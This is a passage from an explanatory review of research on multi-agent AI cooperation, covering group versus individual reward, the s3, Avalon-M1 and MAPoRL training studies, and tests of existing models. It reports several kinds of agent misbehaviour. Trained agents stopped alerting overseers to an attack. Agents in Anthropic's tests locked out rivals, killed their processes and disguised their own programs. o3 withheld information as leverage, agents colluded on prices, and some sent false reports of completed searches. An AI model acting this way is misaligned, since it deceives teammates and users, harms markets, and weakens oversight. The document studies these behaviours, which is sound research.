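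The researchers then paired these agents with partners from separate training runs, in 100 kitchens that none of them had seen. Agents trained in a single kitchen earned nothing, including some that had practised with a range of partners or with a deliberately unpredictable one. Agents trained across many kitchens could work with their new partners. Jha and colleagues think the single-kitchen agents had learned sequences of moves, such as walking to a particular counter, while the others had learned how the task of cooking and delivering works.

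Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in two kitchens that the widely trained agents had not seen. People scored higher with these agents than with agents that had practised in the same kitchens with many simulated partners. They scored higher still with agents trained by the strongest method, which had also practised in those kitchens, but they rated the widely trained agents as more adaptable and less frustrating. The widely trained agents bumped into people less often and tended to get out of the way, which sometimes lowered the score. The researchers suggest that making room for others is a general habit that helps in most kitchens.

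In Overcooked, however, both players always receive the same reward, so an agent never has to give up a reward of its own to make room. The results show that skill at working together can carry over to strangers, but they don't show whether the agents would still make room if each cook earned a reward only for its own dishes.

A later stage of training can also narrow a general skill, even without a change in who receives the reward. When Jha and colleagues trained their agents for another 100 million steps in one kitchen, the agents worked better with new partners there but worse in unfamiliar kitchens. OpenAI believes that its agents' improvised channels grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. This is more plausible if the agents had used the tool for many kinds of work, because agents that had practised collaboration on only one kind of task might not have recognized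 a message board as an opportunity to collaborate.

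## Language models trained with individual and with group reward

Unlike the agents in most of the game experiments, language models have already seen many examples of cooperation in human text, so they might cooperate with less help from the reward. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of this in *s3* by training some teams of language-model agents on group reward and others on individual reward.

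### How s3 trains a team

A team in s3 consists of four copies of one small model. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and cannot see the others' reasoning or discoveries. It can message one teammate or all of them, and it can choose whether to read their messages. The agents have no leader or assigned roles, and they don't take turns. Messages earn no reward in themselves, and they use up some of the roughly 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that each agent can generate.

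Every member of the team receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 if none does. A team that succeeds with 40% of its tokens therefore receives 0.9. A second success adds nothing, whereas it would increase the summed reward in the LessWrong hypothesis. Jha and colleagues chose this rule because a sum would give teams more reward just for being larger, while an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately.

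Training then compares whole teams. Eight teams attempt the same problem without any contact between them, and each team's advantage is

A = (R − average R of the eight teams) / standard deviation of R

Suppose two teams succeed and receive 0.95 each, while six fail and receive nothing. The successful teams have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes everything the successful teams' members wrote more probable and everything the failed teams' members wrote less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Even a member that did nothing useful gets its team's full advantage. Over many comparisons, though, the changes cancel out for behaviour that is equally common in successful and failed teams.

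In the version with individual reward, agents could still send messages, but each was rewarded only for its own success. Training compared all 32 agents with one another instead of comparing the eight teams. Comparing whole groups favours helping more than comparing individuals does, as in the earlier example of helpers and non-helpers.

### Two tasks with different incentives

In the number task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting them is easy, but one agent must first learn the other three numbers. An agent that sends its own number helps only its teammates.

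In the maze task, each agent searches its own copy of the same maze, and all start in the same room. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and one of the 27 rooms at the far end is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves, but a full search can take 780, and a single agent usually doesn't have enough tokens for that many. The whole team succeeds, and the episode ends, when the first agent reaches the exit. Any agent can find the exit alone, but it can save time if it knows where the others have already looked.

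The table gives success rates for groups of four on problems that the agents had not seen in training.

| How the agents were trained | Number task | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward, with messages | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | Not tested |
| Group reward, without messages | Not tested | 70% |
| Alone, then best-of-four | Not tested | 80% |

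### How individually rewarded agents fell silent

Before training, teams solved the number task less than 2% of the time. In about half of the teams, at least one agent never sent its number, and most of the other teams exchanged numbers in one-to-one conversations. Under group reward, agents gradually switched to broadcasting, and by the end of training, each member broadcast once in about 80% of teams. Early in training, teams that broadcast this way succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that held conversations about the same problem, so comparing teams clearly favoured broadcasting.

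Under individual reward, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. Late in training, about three quarters of failed teams had a member that never sent a message. Silent agents submitted the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma. If just one agent withholds its number, only that agent can know all four.

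Training may have added to the problem by comparing each agent's result with the average of all 32 agents. Suppose an agent's message raises each of its three teammates' chances of success by 20 percentage points. The average then rises by 0.6/32, or about 0.02. The sender's own chance hasn't changed, so its result is slightly worse relative to the average, and training makes sending slightly less probable. A developer could avoid this by comparing an agent only with agents outside its team. Individual reward would still give the agent no reason to send its number, but training would not discourage it.

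The agents do not appear to have decided to stay silent by reasoning about reward. The researchers told every version, in the same prompt, that the team would share the reward and that nobody would get a bonus for being right individually. This was false for the individually rewarded agents, but they still learned to share less. In a sample from late in training, silent agents planned to send their number in nearly half of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Many of them had received a teammate's message before sending their own. Among agents interrupted this way, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. They seem to have got caught up in reading and answering without carrying out their plan, and individual reward did not correct this.

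Agents trained to imitate successful teams did better than those trained on individual reward but much worse than those fully trained on group reward. They learned to copy everything the successful teams had done, including sending unnecessary messages. The group's result determined which examples they copied, but training left out the failed teams, so the agents had no failures to compare with the successes to learn which habits mattered. As in CM3's car-merging task, the benefit of group reward depended on how training assigned credit.

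### Demonstrations in the maze

In the maze task, teams whose agents were rewarded individually did about as well as teams with group reward, and about 10 percentage points better than the best of four agents trained alone. The individually rewarded agents clearly cooperated successfully without group reward in the training stage under test, but most of that cooperation came from habits they had before that stage.

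Before any reward training, Jha and colleagues trained the maze agents to imitate a hand-written program that explored a smaller maze. The program's four explorers announced which branch they were entering, reported branches they had finished searching, and avoided branches that a teammate had claimed or ruled out. The agents trained alone imitated the same program without messages. After this imitation stage, the communicating teams already found the exit 85% of the time, compared with 82% for the best of four solo agents. Reward training then raised the teams' success by about 5 percentage points with group reward and 6 with individual reward, but the solo agents did not improve.

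The agents learned the cooperative sub-policy from the demonstrations and kept it under individual reward. Why they kept giving information is less clear. Jha and colleagues point out that teammates' reports help an agent find the exit, but this explains only why an agent should read reports, not why it would send its own. Announcing a branch may serve the agent's own interest by keeping others out of it. But reporting that a branch is empty could help a teammate reach the exit first and take the only reward. The theory predicts that individual reward would eventually weaken this habit. The 200 updates in this experiment may have been too few, or the incentive too weak.

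Without demonstrations, teams trained on group reward found the exit only 13.5% of the time and did no better than the best of four solo agents. They learned to send more messages, but the messages made little difference. Agents often invented exit locations in early messages and often just asked for help in later ones. The researchers did not train an individually rewarded team without demonstrations, so the maze task cannot show whether individual reward could have produced useful cooperation from scratch. In the number task, where the only demonstration was an example message in the prompt, only group reward produced reliable sharing.

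The team without messages did worse than independent agents, partly because every agent saw the doors in the same order and tended to choose the first. Its training had also started from the demonstrations in which explorers communicated, which its agents could no longer do. The 19-point difference between teams with and without messages therefore probably overstates how much communication helped. A fairer measure is the roughly 10-point lead of the team with messages over the best of four solo agents.

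Group reward also did not make the agents' reports reliable. When an agent reported that a branch was empty after seeing half of it or less, the exit was there 13% of the time. In most of these false reports, the agent said it had checked every door. Teams succeeded 61% of the time when a member read a false report about the branch with the exit, and 89% of the time otherwise. An agent that sent a careless report received the same reward as its teammates, so training often reinforced careless reports when the team succeeded anyway.

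### Teams larger than those in training

The researchers also tested the trained agents in teams of up to 16, without further training. In the number task, group reward's lead over individual reward fell from 81 percentage points with four agents to 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. With 16, every method did poorly. An agent in a larger team is more likely to be missing at least one number. If it receives and correctly records each teammate's number 95% of the time, it has the complete set 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% in a team of 16.

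In the maze, larger groups needed cooperation less. If each agent has a 40% chance of finding the exit, at least one of four independent agents will find it 87% of the time, and at least one of eight will find it 98% of the time. Cooperative teams outperformed independent agents by 9 percentage points in groups of four and 7 in groups of six, but by less than one point in groups of eight. Cooperation mainly reduced the number of agents needed. When working alone, agents trained with teammates found the exit 8 points less often than agents trained alone.

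Jha and colleagues caution that they used only two tasks, small models and one training run for each version. They repeated the tests six times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Another run could easily reverse the one-point difference between individual and group reward in the maze, but is unlikely to close the 81-point gap in the number task. Neither task tests whether an agent would give up its own success to help another. The number task shows that agents trained with individual reward may not learn to help even when helping takes only a few tokens.

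### An organization trained on one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applied group reward to a model with 120 billion parameters, compared with about one or two billion at most in s3. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, choose their roles and fire them. All are copies of the same model, share files and a message board, and can read one another's work in full.

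The reward is the total that the organization earns before a time limit, and training gives every agent the same advantage without estimating who contributed what. The time limit makes dividing work worthwhile if doing so lets the organization finish more. The researchers trained the model on 147 sets of tasks, including software projects, scientific research and financial trading.

The agents helped one another more as training went on. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. These changes fit what group reward should encourage, but the researchers had no individually rewarded organization for comparison. They also penalized the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than the task allowed, so the shared result was not the only incentive to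 work as a group.

After training, an organization of up to eight specialists scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Much of this gain came from doing more work rather than working together. On the benchmarks where the organization had an advantage, a single agent made to generate as many tokens recovered about four fifths of it. When eight agents worked separately and the best answer was then selected, their average score was within a point of the organization's. The larger benefit was speed. By a standardized estimate that ignores system delays, the organization reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time and a little over half the separate agents' time.

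NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which was trained from the same base model as Avalon-M1 but in a different way, scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks as an organization of eight specialists than as a single agent. This suggests that Avalon-M1 learned something useful about working in an organization. However, Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron may just have been unfamiliar with the tools. A better comparison would have been a single agent trained on the same tasks for the same amount of time, but they lacked the computing resources to train one.

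### Behaviour outside the tasks that were rewarded

The researchers also placed Avalon-M1 agents in cooperation games they had not been trained on. In a public goods game, after 50 training steps, agents contributed about half of what they had. They contributed 81% after 100 steps, 31% after 150, and about half after 200. When they could punish one another for not contributing, they contributed at least 94% throughout.

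In another game, each of eight hunters chose between hunting a hare for a guaranteed reward and hunting a stag for a larger reward, which required at least six hunters. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% between training steps 50 and 200. The agents' reasoning more often expressed concern that the others would not cooperate, but it did not express more self-interest. Learning to work with teammates on rewarded tasks did not steadily increase the agents' trust in others elsewhere.

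A third scenario more closely resembles the sacrifice in the July incident. Eight crew members share a limited supply of air, and six can survive only if the other two leave, which means almost certain death. Some agents volunteered at every stage of training that the researchers tested. Until step 190, enough of them left in time in all 270 runs, and the average number of unnecessary deaths fell.

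At step 200, however, two of the 30 crews ran out of air. They had drawn lots, but most of the agents drawn refused to leave and nobody took their place. Group reward did not steadily increase the willingness to sacrifice. The model may already have had that willingness before group-reward training, since the earliest test came 50 steps in.

Cooperation inside the organization also did not extend to the people overseeing it. In a scenario based on the July incident, Avalon-M1 agents refused to join an attack, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team to it fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organization. There was no individually rewarded version for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether group reward in particular was responsible.

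### Training with partners that also learn

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models must train together to collaborate well. Several models answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A scoring model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct.

The reward for an agent's answer combines the answer's own score with the effect it may have on later rounds. With two agents, two rounds and no discounting, half of the reward for an agent's first answer comes from that answer's score, a quarter from the agent's second answer, and a quarter from its partner's second answer. The reward for its last answer depends only on that answer. An agent therefore benefits from giving its partner a useful idea early, but less than it benefits from being right itself.

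Park and colleagues report that training models individually was not enough to produce effective collaboration. Training them together improved collaboration on several benchmarks, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Joint training gives each agent a partner that is also learning and makes part of its reward depend on that partner's result, so the improvement may not be due to group reward alone.

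Their simplified game shows that a learning partner can matter even if each agent cares only about its own reward. In each round, an agent can work independently or contribute an unfinished idea that may help solve the problem later. Call the immediate reward for independent work I, the lower one for contributing C, and the reward once the agents have solved the problem together S. In a two-round version with a fixed partner, contributing is worthwhile if the partner contributes with probability of at least

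(I − C) / (S − I)

With I at 0.6, C at 0.3 and S at 1, collaborating is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner contributes with a probability of at least 0.75. If the partner contributes 70% of the time, the agent does better by working independently. When both agents learn, the analysis by Park and colleagues predicts that they will collaborate if S exceeds both 2I − C and 3C − 2I. These values are 0.9 and −0.3 here, so two learning agents should collaborate with the same rewards.

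The researchers found the same pattern in longer simulated games. An agent trained against a partner with a fixed chance of contributing tended to avoid collaboration, whereas two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more. But the fixed partner never responded to the agent's actions, unlike some of the fixed programs that taught agents to cooperate in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. The result therefore doesn't show that agents need group reward. Both agents in this game benefit from solving the problem, so individual reward can sustain collaboration once each expects the other to contribute.

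### What subagents are rewarded for

Suppose an orchestrator must compile a list of suppliers in ten countries and assigns one country to each subagent. A developer could reward a subagent for finding the suppliers in its own country, for the quality of the complete list, or for its estimated contribution to that list. The choice matters when a subagent with an easy country could stop early and help another with a difficult one. The first reward discourages this, but the other two can make it worthwhile.

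Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoids the choice between individual and group reward. Zarov and colleagues explain that its training method, PARL, updates only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents frozen. Moonshot did this because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result, and because training all of them could be unstable. The orchestrator can learn when to ask for help and how to divide work, but anything the subagents know about giving help has to come from their earlier training.

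Avalon-M1, by contrast, trains the chief executive and the specialists on the organization's total reward. Since they all share weights, the model learns to assign work, carry it out for others and offer help. Zarov and colleagues also describe methods that estimate each agent's contribution, for example by comparing the result with the likely result without that agent. This gives a subagent less credit for a success it didn't contribute to, but the estimate can introduce errors of its own.

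*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a longer-lasting kind of team. A lead agent creates named teammates that stay available throughout a project. They work on the same code, message one another and share a task list. According to Zarov and colleagues, the reward combines the team's result with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for taking too long.

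A collaboration bonus can help training get started when agents rarely cooperate on their own, but it can also encourage collaboration that does not improve the result. If agents receive a bonus of 0.05 for a discussion that lowers their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and success is worth 1, the discussion still raises their expected reward by 0.03. The penalty for delay may discourage this, but only if the discussion takes long enough. In s3, agents received no such bonus and had to spend tokens on their messages, so an increase in communication was more likely to mean that communication helped.

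OpenAI had trained the models in the July incident to launch subagents, but that alone does not show that they had been trained with group reward. If OpenAI updated only the orchestrator, the models could have learned to seek help without learning to give it. If it also trained the subagents on the final result, the models could have learned to treat the success of a larger project as their own goal. Even then, they would have had no individual score to give up for the group, and they might only have learned to follow instructions.

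### High team scores without cooperation

A rising team score does not show that agents have learned to cooperate, even when they all receive the same reward. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with roughly two to four billion parameters to play three games, always using the team's total reward. Each agent chose from a menu of actions, such as cleaning a patch of river or picking up an onion, and ordinary software worked out the individual movements.

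Without the menu, training with group reward did not help the agents. In a version of the river-cleaning game, the untrained model fired its cleaning beam about 96% of the time but never turned to face the dirt. After training, it fired the beam 98% of the time and still collected no apples, because it had made no successful attempts for training to reinforce.

With the menu, the agents in the river game divided the work without any instructions about roles. Three ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and the seventh hardly moved. The cleaners gave up apples so that the others could eat. Each agent had a small set of its own trainable weights on top of a shared model. When the agents shared all their weights instead, the team collected almost no apples. Mao and Perrault think that learning to clean and learning to eat interfered with each other. But Baker's hiders and the agents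 in Avalon-M1 divided work despite sharing all their weights, so separate weights are not always necessary.

A team score can also understate a change in behaviour. In the apple-harvesting game, training increased the harvest from about 77 to 98 apples. Before training, agents destroyed all six patches about halfway through the episode. After training, an average of about 2.5 patches survived to the end because some agents waited while others ate.

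The most misleading score came from Overcooked. In one kitchen, each cook could make and deliver soup alone. In another, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and serving window, so they had to pass items across a counter.

| Result after training | Either cook can work alone | The cooks need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered by the pair | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Soups delivered by each cook alone | 4 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
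| Items passed across the counter | None | Necessary for every soup |

The pairs delivered similar numbers of soups but had learned different behavior. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, one agent did almost all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. The waiting agent still received the full team reward, so it had little reason to change. In the other kitchen, the agents had to coordinate to earn any reward, and they learned to do so from group reward.

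Mao and Perrault observed the general difference between score and cooperation across several models and training runs, but examined the exact division of roles in only one run. They could tell the two kitchens apart only by recording what each cook did and testing each cook without its partner.

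## How existing language models behave when put together

Researchers can also place copies of a finished model in one environment and observe how they behave without further training. This test shows which cooperative behaviors the model already has, but rarely where they came from, because companies publish little about how they train their models. The developer may have used group reward even if the researchers did not.

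### Sharing findings

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents worked on the same problem with no leader or assigned roles. In some groups, the agents could read and write in a shared log and see how well one another's attempts had scored. In others, the agents worked separately with the same resources, and the best result counted (a best-of-N comparison).

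The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes these games alone. The table gives the share of games that a group completed.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working separately, best result | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the communicating team | 13 | 33 |

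Most of this gain came from a few games. In one of them, none of 64 solo attempts succeeded, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The teams of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the extra tokens don't explain the gain. Matching a team took 33 separate agents, which together used almost five times as many tokens as the team.

Communication also helped the typical member. On the benchmark's official score, which rewards finishing levels in few moves, an agent working alone averaged 3.8% and a member of a team of five averaged 8.9%. An agent that cared only about its own score would therefore want to join such a team, though it might do even better by reading the log without writing to it.

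In a second test, agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled cells, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. Another agent rebuilt the idea from the message alone and made it fast enough to be useful, and a third extended it to count the walls of the box. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the best published result.

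Park and colleagues did not train the agents to do any of this, but they told each one in the prompt to claim a different approach, publish its findings with evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. So the agents didn't have to invent a way of cooperating. They also all had the same objective, and none had to give up a result of its own.

The models' earlier training may also have helped. In a third test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working together compressed a program that recognizes handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four copies working alone got it down to 3,160. OpenAI has said it trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool, so this result doesn't show what a model would do without multi-agent training. Little is public about whether Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 alongside other agents.

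Communicating did not always help. Agents that worked separately did better than agents that communicated until each had used about 400,000 tokens, and five agents splitting one agent's budget did worse than one agent alone. On a set of command-line tasks where agents often could not tell whether a partial solution was good, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

### Joint work and conflicting instructions

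Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of its models interacted. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With this setup, copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

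So the team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the code that the separate agents had to search. Within that code, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The clearer difference is that the team's members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common.

Anthropic also tested agents on building one program together, where they can't ignore one another's mistakes as they mostly can when searching for flaws. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups were told to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

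The models differed in how they shared the work. Groups of 80 copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked on one another's code.

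Sonnet 4.6 did badly on the software project but gained a lot from communicating in the puzzle games. The puzzle games may have been easier to work on together because an agent could use or ignore another's discovery, and could see from the score whether it worked. In the software project, one agent's change could break another's work. A model can therefore be good at using help without being good at work in which agents depend on one another.

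In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. All the models quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own programs as someone else's. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

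Before reaching truces, Mythos-class agents had often locked the others out, and only later reversed this. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program, and the losers then abandoned their own instructions. This resembles sacrificing one's own task to help others, but the losers may have given up very little, because the alternative was an endless fight that might have left nobody with a working program.

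In the LessWrong debate, someone claimed that these models lacked multi-agent training. If so, the experiments would show what agents do without group reward. Some of Anthropic's remarks are consistent with the claim. It writes that agents work well with other agents they can treat as tools but have trouble treating other agents as lasting peers, and it calls for new environments that put social pressure on models. However, Anthropic does not say in its account how it trained any of the models, and it could have made the same remarks about models that had some multi-agent training but needed more.

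Poor coordination also doesn't show that such training was absent, since the teams in *s3* often sent false reports even after training on group reward. Sonnet 5's better teamwork could come from training with other agents or from greater skill with shared code. The experiments therefore aren't evidence for or against the need for group reward until Anthropic says more about the training.

### Information that costs nothing to share

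Building a game together is hard, so an agent that is willing to help may still fail. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made helping as easy as possible. Ten copies of a model start with different pieces of information and play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request or send any piece without penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy.

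An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits, so sending information doesn't change its earnings. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request it receives and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks, which the researchers treat as the maximum.

They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the software requested every missing piece and the agents only had to reply. With automatic replies, the agents had to ask, and the software always sent what they asked for.

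| Model | Normal play | Automatic replies | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of the maximum only when software answered requests on its behalf. Having software make the requests instead did not help. The model could work out what it needed and finish its tasks, but the group failed when o3 had to decide whether to reply.

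The private notes written by o3 suggest that it often withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market and agents could achieve nothing by trading information that they couldn't achieve by sharing it freely.

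The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. In normal play, it answered about 95% of requests, but its group completed only a third as many tasks when requests were automatic. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why it did worse when requests specified exactly what its partners needed. It may have received more requests than it could handle, or it may have relied on proposing exchanges, which automatic requests did not allow.

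A small payment for each piece shared, equal to 10% of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed, though o3 still reached only about half of the maximum. Explicit instructions to ask, send and submit raised that number by 83%. Telling an agent to pursue a group's goal evidently differs from training it on group reward, because the instruction describes the goal but doesn't strengthen any behaviour that serves it.

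### Models trained to think alone

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, attributes earlier models' poor teamwork to their training. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he said on a podcast in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained its previous reasoning models to think alone. He said that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning and that they seemed inclined to work by themselves.

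OpenAI's o3 is an earlier reasoning model, so Brown's description probably applies to it, though the newsletter doesn't report him naming it. Distraction could explain another of Yadav and colleagues' findings, that in normal play o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, but had no such difficulty when the software handled the replies. Distraction doesn't explain the notes about bargaining, however, because deciding to hold out for a better deal is a different problem from losing track of work.

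If Brown is right, solo training can make it harder for an agent even to use help, although individual reward should favour using it once other agents are present. An agent trained alone has never had to read a message partway through its reasoning and then return to its work. Solo training doesn't necessarily have this effect in every model, though. Gemini-2.5-Pro also reasons before it answers, and it shared almost perfectly in Yadav and colleagues' test. Google may have trained it differently, so the comparison doesn't show which part of training matters.

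Brown also called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train", and OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. But he attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. His explanation gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who expected sufficiently intelligent agents to cooperate without group reward, although OpenAI changed the models' training as well as their general ability.

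### Cooperation between selfish agents

Unlike Yadav and colleagues, who told their agents to help the group, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told theirs to maximize their own points. Their paper, *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and paired the models in every combination.

When the agents played only once, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. This follows from the instructions, which told them to be selfish. In two of the four games, defecting brings more points whatever the other player does, and the other two lead to the same result after a few more steps of reasoning. So their defection doesn't show that the models would refuse to help without that instruction.

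GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, partly because it played poorly. In some cases, it identified defecting as the better choice but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. A model can therefore look more cooperative because it is worse at following its instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 2 each and two defectors receive 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives 0.

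With a contract, the players agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then keeps 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A player whose partner defects also does better by cooperating, because it receives the payment of 2 and would get 1 by defecting. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice whether the partner cooperates or defects.

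With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, knowing its plan beforehand. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate but, if only one delegates, defect for that player. Under this plan, if one player delegates, the other receives 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself.

With repetition, the same two players play again after each round with a probability of 0.8, well above the 0.5 needed for lasting cooperation to be stable with these payoffs.

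In the Reputation setup, players get a new partner each round but can see that partner's record. In a richer version, they can also see how the partner's former partners had behaved.

The next table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Average | After selection |
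|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, richer record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the richer form of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, as long as any repeated game is likely enough to continue. It also remains stable for everyone to defect, so the proof doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts worked best because an agent can easily see how they change its rewards. A reputation record takes more interpretation, and the models handled it badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

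The selection step changed how common each model was without training any of them. It favoured cooperation because models that cooperated earned more under these rules. The models mostly justified cooperation as being in their own interest, so they did not need to value the other player's result. A developer that rewards agents individually could use such rules instead of group reward where it can enforce payments or provide a trusted mediator.

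### Copies that act alike

Anthropic's pricing experiment shows that selfish agents can also cooperate without a contract. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

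This was probably easier because the agents were copies of one model, and copies often make the same choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the shared code the same name. In theory, this similarity can make cooperation worthwhile under individual reward, since an agent that cooperates can expect its copies to do the same.

But copies can also make the same mistake. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents' choices were similar enough that restraint would have benefited them all, but they didn't hold back.

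Agents may also misjudge how similar they are. Tewolde reports that models generally cooperate more when given a higher score for their partner's similarity to them, and that it makes little difference whether the score comes from a meaningful or an arbitrary test. The models also tend to overestimate how similar other models are to them. An agent might therefore make a sacrifice because it wrongly expects others to reason as it does.

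### Human text as a source of cooperation

The simple pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. Anthropic's agents needed at most three, presumably because they had already learned from human text what a price agreement was. A model can learn about cooperation in the same way. On programming forums, answers often follow questions. In software project records, reviews follow proposed changes, and people who find faults report how to reproduce them. A model that can predict such text has learned how people ask for help, give it and divide work, even if it was never rewarded for cooperating.

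An agent can therefore learn from human text the cooperative sub-policies that the LessWrong respondent thought it would need before training with others. An agent that has only repaired code by itself may still recognize a message board and know what people write there.

But human text also contains haggling, sabotage and price-fixing. The behaviour a model draws on depends partly on what its situation resembles. The notes from o3 read like a negotiator's, although colleagues in that setting would simply have shared. Anthropic writes that models have inherited the content of human social history but not necessarily the disposition it produced in people. A person who never returns favours may lose friends or a job, but a model can learn to describe reciprocity without ever having depended on it.

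The finished models in these tests learned from human text, but companies also trained them to answer users' questions. A model may answer another agent partly because the agent's message looks like one from a user, so it could help for nothing in return without either group reward or any lasting concern for the other agent. Separating these influences requires testing the same model at different stages of its training. *CoopShift* (2026) does this with models whose developers released the version trained on text, the version then trained on example answers, and the final version. It concludes that later training amplifies the "memory curse", a tendency to cooperate less when the model sees more of a game's history. Human text may therefore supply cooperative habits that later training weakens, at least in some repeated games.

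### Why capable models may not help

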